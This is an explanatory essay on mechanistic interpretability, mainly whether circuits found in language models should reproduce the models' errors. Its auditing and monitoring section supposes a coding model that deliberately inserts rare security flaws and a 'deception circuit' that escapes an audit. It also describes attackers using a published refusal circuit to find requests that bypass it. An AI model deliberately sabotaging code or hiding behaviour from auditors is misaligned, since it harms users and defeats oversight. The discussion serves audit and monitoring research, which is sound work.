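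Interpreting the results took a good deal of judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on how to classify the failure pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 83% of the programming cases. The researchers also tried to group 23 harder cases automatically, first by how relevance built up across the layers and then by where it came from. The two groupings were almost entirely different, and no clear set of failure types emerged.

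### Predicting a failure without explaining it

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5 7B operates websites. At each step, the model received a list of available actions and had to choose one, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the options.

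This study used probes and patching instead of attribution graphs. A probe could predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. The study then steered the model by shifting its internal vectors in the direction learned by a similar probe from slightly later in the process. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

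That repair is useful, but it doesn't show why the model invents actions. Much of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, so the probe had learned something partly tied to the JSON format.

Attempts to find the responsible components did much worse. The best combination of attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Interfering with single components could make the model fail, but not in the way it naturally did. When the researchers amplified one MLP tenfold, the model produced a long string of zeros, whereas its natural mistakes were plausible names like "Search make, model, or keyword". Counting failures alone would not reveal this difference, which is also why error agreement requires the same wrong answer.

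Even the valid actions didn't all depend on the same information. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions, the model often failed if the list was its only source. But in about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history. A single circuit for "choosing a valid action" would therefore combine at least two ways of succeeding.

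### When the substitute works differently

Adding the error e back guarantees that the substitute gives the same output as the model on the prompt, so matching outputs aren't evidence that the two work in the same way.

Suppose an MLP multiplies by combining many rough numerical rules, as Llama 3 appears to do. A transcoder might match the MLP's output with one feature for 7 × 8 and another for 6 × 9. Its reconstruction error would be small and the graph would be easy to read. But when the model got 7 × 8 wrong, a reader would infer from the graph that the model had stored that product incorrectly, when it had not stored it at all.

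*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) raises this objection to methods that rely on substitutes, including cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. This can shorten graphs, but it could also hide intermediate steps that the model carries out in sequence.

Changing a feature and watching the result is a useful check, but it's most informative in the original model. Zhao and colleagues analyzed a version of Llama with its MLPs replaced, so their two corrections are more direct evidence about the modified model than about Llama itself.

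### A circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez avoid the problem by searching the original model for a separate circuit for each prompt, which they call a query circuit. Its edges are the same kind as in an ordinary circuit, but Wu and Barez score them with EAP-IG on a single prompt instead of a whole dataset.

The usual faithfulness formula can give absurd results for one prompt, as Miller and colleagues found on IOI. Wu and Barez therefore use a score that can't go below 0 or above 1:

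NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. "Model" and "circuit" are the model's and the circuit's scores on the prompt, and "corrupted" is the model's score when the key information is missing. A circuit scores lower on NDF if it favours the right answer too much or too little.

One of their examples shows why this matters for errors. On a multiple-choice question about marketing, Llama-3.2 1B gave the right option a probability 0.04 below the average of the wrong ones, so it must have preferred a wrong answer. With the question removed, the difference was −0.16. A circuit with 5,000 edges leaned towards the right option, with a difference of +0.10. This circuit scored 2.15 on ordinary faithfulness, apparently better than a perfect 1, but 0 on NDF.

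Finding a good circuit from one prompt is difficult because estimates of each edge's importance are noisy. Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each multiple-choice question, found a circuit from each version, and kept the one with the highest NDF on the original. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about half of the edges to reach the same NDF.

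Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used to score them inflates the result. But in one subject, astronomy, the best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone can't explain why the small circuits succeeded.

The score also seems to reflect causal influence. Wu and Barez used prompts like "The doctor said that", which GPT-2 small strongly prefers to continue with one gender. For each prompt, they removed gender-related features found in the best and worst circuits. Removing those from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

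However, an NDF of 0.6 doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Suppose the model's logit difference is −0.5, so it is wrong, and its difference on the corrupted prompt is +1.0. A circuit with a difference of +0.1 has an NDF of 0.6 but answers correctly. Wu and Barez average over all prompts and don't report right and wrong answers separately, so their results don't show how often query circuits reproduce the model's errors.

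Even a perfect match would be limited evidence, because a query circuit has to match the model on only one input. Testing the circuit on small variations of the prompt would provide more evidence. For the prompt about Sara and Courtney, a good circuit should change its answer when the model does, such as when "bone" becomes "snack".

### A different circuit or a disturbed one

If each prompt has its own circuit, the model might make mistakes because it uses a different circuit on those prompts, rather than because the usual one fails. A circuit found from correct answers would then not explain the errors, even if it described the correct answers accurately.

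Only 30% to 50% of the edges in the query circuits for IOI also appear in the circuit for the whole task, even though all the prompts seem to require the same skill. But circuits for the same prompt can differ greatly too. Wu and Barez compared the task circuit with six circuits for one sentence, found from the original and five other versions of it. Each circuit contained 500 edges, but only 66 edges appeared in all seven.

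Much of the variation could therefore come from the search. To show that errors use a different circuit, researchers would need to find several circuits for each prompt. The circuits for errors would then have to differ from those for successes by more than circuits for the same prompt differ from each other. Researchers would also need to compare errors with correct answers that the model only narrowly favored, since a close decision may involve more components whether the answer is right or wrong.

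None of the graph studies makes this comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' patching experiments on IOI, the usual heads still wrote the answer in most of the errors they traced, which suggests that these errors came from a disturbed circuit rather than a separate one.

The web agent may be different, because it can find a valid action either in the list or in its own history. If it relied on its history when it should have used the list, the action could be wrong even though every component was working normally. Aghzal and colleagues didn't establish that this happens, and they explain why it would be hard to test. When they removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, so the other cases didn't contain the mistake they wanted to study. The two runs could also be on different pages after a single different action, which would leave little to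 compare.

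## What a gap between success and failure means for claims of understanding

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit must reproduce a model's particular mistakes before it can explain the model's behaviour. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers offer a circuit as an explanation of how a model behaves on a task.
2. The model's wrong answers are part of that behaviour.
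3. A circuit explains an answer only if it gives the same answer when researchers ablate everything outside it.
4. So a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's errors doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

Critics can hardly deny that wrong answers are part of a model's behaviour. They are more likely to say that they offered the circuit only to explain how the model succeeds at the task, not to explain its behaviour.

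They could also question whether a circuit has to produce an error by itself. "The S-inhibition heads steer the model away from Courtney, and the word 'bone' weakens them" is a reasonable explanation of an error, and it adds only one outside influence to the old circuit. But someone had to discover that influence, and nothing in the circuit indicated it. Zhang and colleagues write that an explanation that removes a failure cannot by itself identify why the failure happened.

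### Why matching the errors isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues call reproducing a model's errors a necessary but insufficient test. A circuit can give the same wrong answers as the model without containing whatever causes them in the model, most simply through a bias in the circuit's output.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 IOI prompts right and the other ten wrong because of the object in the sentence. A circuit that ignores the object gets all 100 right. Its logit difference happens to be only +0.5 on the ten prompts the model gets wrong, perhaps because they contain unusual names, and at least +2 on the rest. If a researcher subtracts 1 from the circuit's logit difference on every prompt, the difference becomes −0.5 on those ten and stays positive on the others. Correct agreement and error agreement are now both 100%, even though the circuit still ignores the object that caused the model's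 errors.

Changing the object from "bone" to "snack" would expose the coincidence, because the model switches to the correct name but the biased circuit still gives the wrong one. Real biases rarely match a model's errors this well by chance. The one that Zhang and colleagues added to the 26-head circuit reproduced only a fifth of the errors.

Cummins describes a similar imitation, a third multiplying machine that also calculates how long repeated addition would have taken and times its answers to match. An observer who measured only the delays would wrongly conclude that it used repeated addition. But the observer might be able to disable the timing without disabling the multiplication, or might find that the imitation breaks down on very large numbers. Researchers can test a circuit in the same two ways, by intervening on its parts and by trying prompts unlike the ones they used to find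 it.

Even a careful explanation that survives such tests may be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Researchers proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

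### Explaining only the capability

A circuit that explains only a language model's correct answers could still be accurate, and it could help researchers identify what went wrong when the model makes an error. Similarly, a textbook account of how the heart pumps blood is correct even though it leaves out most of the ways a heart can fail. Doctors need that account because they can't identify a fault without knowing how a healthy heart works.

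There are good reasons to want an account of only the correct answers. GPT-2 small learned to predict text, and researchers chose IOI from the many tasks it can do. Its 884 errors may have little in common except that researchers count them as wrong. A circuit that covered all of them might be mostly a list of exceptions, whereas the 26 heads describe a mechanism that recurs across thousands of sentences.

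Understanding a system also doesn't require predicting everything it does. Cummins points out that we can explain the path of a falling leaf, although predicting it would be hopeless.

Mueller and colleagues consider it valid to study either a capability or the full behaviour, so they proposed both CPR and CMD. Their benchmark favours tasks that models can do, and they say that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task used the same benchmark and included only model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy.

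But researchers who claim only to explain a capability can't always ignore the errors. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper about whether language models have minds, argues that we can still credit a system with a capability after it fails if something other than a lack of that capability better explains the failure. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so its capability is hardly in doubt. Qwen, though, got 46% of the Challenge science questions wrong, so anyone who presents a circuit as the way Qwen answers such questions needs some explanation of why it fails so often.

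People can make mistakes about things they know because they get tired or distracted, but some researchers doubt that language models have capabilities separate from their behaviour. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper suggests keeping the distinction by treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which this helps. On a test about someone's false belief, a model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability.

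That defence doesn't work for IOI. The test already compares the two names' logits directly, and GPT-2 small still gives "Courtney" the higher one. Researchers would instead have to distinguish the mechanism that finds the right name from whatever disturbs it inside the model, and to do that they need to identify the disturbance.

The comparison with the heart is also a little too generous to circuit explanations. A diseased heart differs physically from a healthy one, but GPT-2 small uses the same weights for its right and wrong answers. Its mistakes are more like optical illusions, which people with healthy eyes see too. Books about vision do cover illusions, because illusions help show how normal vision works.

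### Three kinds of error

How much an error counts against a circuit depends on where it comes from.

Suppose a neuron outside the circuit raises the logit of the subject's name after certain words, so that the model gives the wrong answer where the circuit alone gives the right one. The circuit can still be a correct account of how the model succeeds on other prompts, but it omits something that decides the model's answer here, so it fails as an account of behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion that supports this reading. Under their criterion, a failure isn't good evidence that a system lacks a competence if it comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its success.

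The IOI errors fit this case only partly. The heads that read the object are outside the original circuit, but much of their effect passes through the S-inhibition heads inside it. They may also do more than interfere. Under resample ablation, the extended circuit also matched more of the model's correct answers. If the heads that read the object contributed to that improvement, the original circuit is incomplete even as an account of the capability.

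An error can also come from the circuit's own rule when the input is unusual. If a prompt repeats Mary's name as well as John's, the rule "discard the name that occurs twice" leaves no answer, and GPT-2 small makes far more mistakes. If the circuit made the same mistakes on these prompts, that would support it as an account of both the capability and the model's behaviour. If it answered them correctly, then either it doesn't follow the proposed rule or the mistakes have another cause.

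Errors of this kind count against the competence by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, because they arise in the parts that explain success. They show that researchers overstated the capability. GPT-2 small can find the name that isn't repeated, which is usually the indirect object. The consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied compare two numbers. This often catches a wrong sum but misses it when the same error appears twice.

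When two answers are nearly tied, we learn very little from a circuit's error, because a slight inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to reverse the choice. Such an error shows that the circuit has limited precision and doesn't need a special explanation.

Near-ties also make it unreasonable to require a circuit to match every error. In a large enough set of prompts, omitting almost any component will change the answer on a few of them, so only something close to the whole model could meet that requirement. Zhang and colleagues don't set a threshold. A fairer standard would be for a circuit to match errors about as often as it matches correct answers with similar margins, as long as it matches both at a useful rate. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit falls far short of this standard, matching 95% of the close correct answers but 15% of the errors.

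### Five claims and the evidence for them

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "explain" for claims that need different evidence:

| Claim about a circuit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can do the task | The circuit gives correct answers without the rest of the model, far more often than random circuits of the same size |
| It matches the model's choices | Agreement is high on correct answers and, separately, on errors |
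| It identifies the cause of a particular error | Adding the suspected cause to a successful run produces the same wrong answer, and removing it from the failed run restores the right one |
| It predicts new errors | Researchers use the circuit to pick prompts in advance, and the model fails on them more often than on similar prompts |
| It shows how to repair errors | A change based on the circuit corrects errors, leaves correct answers alone and works better than changes made without it |

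Barez and colleagues propose measures for several of these claims. Their sufficiency score is the circuit's average score on a task divided by the model's. It is suitable for showing that a circuit can do the task, but, like faithfulness, it barely changes when the circuit misses rare errors. They also suggest measuring specificity, which compares how much removing a circuit affects its own task with how much it affects others. If removing it changes the score on its own task by 3 and the scores on two other tasks by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 75%.

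Another of their measures, behavioural coverage, is the share of prompts on which removing the circuit has at least some minimum effect. It could easily mislead readers about how well a circuit matches the model. Removing the 26 heads would probably change the logit difference a good deal on the prompt about Sara and Courtney. That prompt would then count as covered, even though the circuit and the model choose different names.

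To identify the cause of an error, researchers need to show that they can both produce the error and correct it. Zhang and colleagues call it recovery when a change makes the circuit give the model's wrong answer, and repair when a change restores the correct one. Recovery alone could rely on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, while repair alone could compensate for the real cause without changing it. Strengthening the reliable heads in the bracket experiments may have compensated in this way.

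Predicting errors doesn't require knowing their cause. Cummins notes that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and that Newton's explanation didn't improve the predictions. The classifiers that use attribution graphs are a bit like tide tables, because they predict errors better than chance without showing what produces them.

Barez and colleagues would test an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour. On ordinary IOI prompts, someone who always predicts that GPT-2 small will answer correctly will be right 99.1% of the time, so even a perfect explanation could add only 0.9 percentage points. A much better test would use equal numbers of prompts that the model gets wrong and prompts that it only narrowly gets right.

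For repairs, they suggest comparing how often people fix errors with and without the explanation. An explanation is easier to use this way if each part of a system has its own job. Cummins observes that manufactured things are often arranged like this because it makes faults easier to diagnose and repair. Training does not guarantee this arrangement. The S-inhibition heads take part in both right and wrong answers, so turning them off would not repair the errors.

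A circuit can support some of these claims but not others. The 26-head circuit can do the IOI task and helped Wang and colleagues find prompts that cause more errors, but it matches few of the model's ordinary errors. Rai and colleagues repaired bracket errors without establishing what caused them.

### Auditing and monitoring

A circuit that misses rare errors is a bigger problem if those errors are dangerous. Barez and colleagues distinguish auditing a model, which means looking for problems such as hidden backdoors during evaluation, from monitoring its internal activity while people use it. For auditing, they prioritize recall, the share of real problems that an audit finds.

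Suppose a coding model deliberately inserts a security flaw in one answer out of 10,000. A circuit could match the model on 99.99% of its answers and include none of the mechanism that produces the flaws. Auditors would need about a million answers to measure error agreement on 100 flaws, and they would have to recognise each flaw. Even high error agreement would be evidence only about the kinds of flaw they had found.

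Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit in which auditors examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no "deception circuit". The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state what they examined, for example the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. This is more honest, but the search could still miss a component that matters only in rare failures, because its average score could be low.

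They also warn against assuming that removing a harmful circuit eliminates the behaviour, because a backup pathway might take over. GPT-2 small's backup name movers show that this can happen.

Attackers can make a rare failure common. If researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model can look for requests that don't activate the circuit. A low error rate on ordinary prompts would then offer little protection.

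Barez and colleagues list behavioural tests, probes and automated audits by language models as methods for auditing, but not circuit discovery. They do include it among the methods for monitoring, though they point out that monitors can fail silently and recommend combining them with safeguards based on the model's outputs.

A circuit with low error agreement may still be useful for monitoring. A monitor reads the circuit's components while the whole model is running, so those components receive their normal inputs. On IOI, the object changes the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which are in the original circuit. A monitor reading those heads might detect something unusual even though the circuit alone gives the correct answer. It would be less likely to detect an error from a component that bypasses the circuit and writes directly to the output.

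A circuit that leaves out the model's errors could even serve as an alarm, although Zhang and colleagues don't propose this. A developer could run the circuit alongside the model and flag every prompt on which they disagree. The results below are calculated from their test with 26,000 prompts and 225 errors:

| Circuit | Prompts flagged | Model errors among them | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
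| Original | 363 | 193 | 86% |
| Extended | 332 | 56 | 25% |

The original circuit makes a much better alarm because it reproduces fewer of the model's errors. The extended circuit explains the model's behaviour better, but it repeats most of the mistakes that the alarm is supposed to catch. On IOI, a few lines of code could check for the repeated name, so an alarm like this would be worth having only on tasks with no easy way to check the answer, and only if the circuit were accurate on those tasks.

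### The cost of covering errors

The extended IOI circuit has more than three times as many parts as the original, but in the main test it agreed with the model on only 31 more prompts out of 26,000 than the original did, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points.

The extended circuit is also much harder to understand. Going from 26 parts to 89 raises the maximum number of pairs that could interact from 325 to 3,916. Wang and colleagues sorted the original circuit's heads into seven classes and summarised the algorithm in three steps. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes through the extension but did not assign a role to each of the 63 added parts.

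According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They think some loss may be unavoidable when researchers translate a network into something people can understand. The loss is also hard to estimate, because nobody can read the original computation directly.

Some methods of simplifying circuits could remove the parts that explain an error. One of the best entries in the BlackboxNLP shared task filtered out edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Its circuits closely matched the models' average preference for the correct answer, but the organisers suggest that the filter may have suppressed components with strong but inconsistent effects. An edge that usually favours the correct answer and occasionally works against it might be what a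 researcher needs to explain a mistake.

Barez and colleagues also warn against requiring complete understanding of a model before anyone can use it. They argue that partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general services, and that waiting also has drawbacks. They make an exception for high-stakes uses, where a circuit's omissions would matter more.

Researchers can use different circuits for different purposes. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in short proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. From each model, they extracted a small core circuit that preserved the correct prediction and a broader graph that also included the components around it. They argue that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour, so researchers should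 state which circuit a claim is about and how they found it.

Their results show that these choices can change the conclusion. The most important attention heads in two models overlapped heavily when they broke ties between equally scored heads with a fixed rule, but far less when they broke ties at random.

They also found components that mattered for proofs combining several rules but were not in the core circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from one model made it worse at the combined proofs, but it could still do most of the simple ones. A circuit for the simple proofs would therefore be a reasonable account of that capability but leave out parts the model needs for harder cases.

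For IOI, researchers could present the 26 heads as an account of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, and list the additions separately with the errors each group helps to reproduce. Readers would still have a compact explanation of the capability, and they could see which errors have a known cause without having to infer this from one score for all 89 parts.
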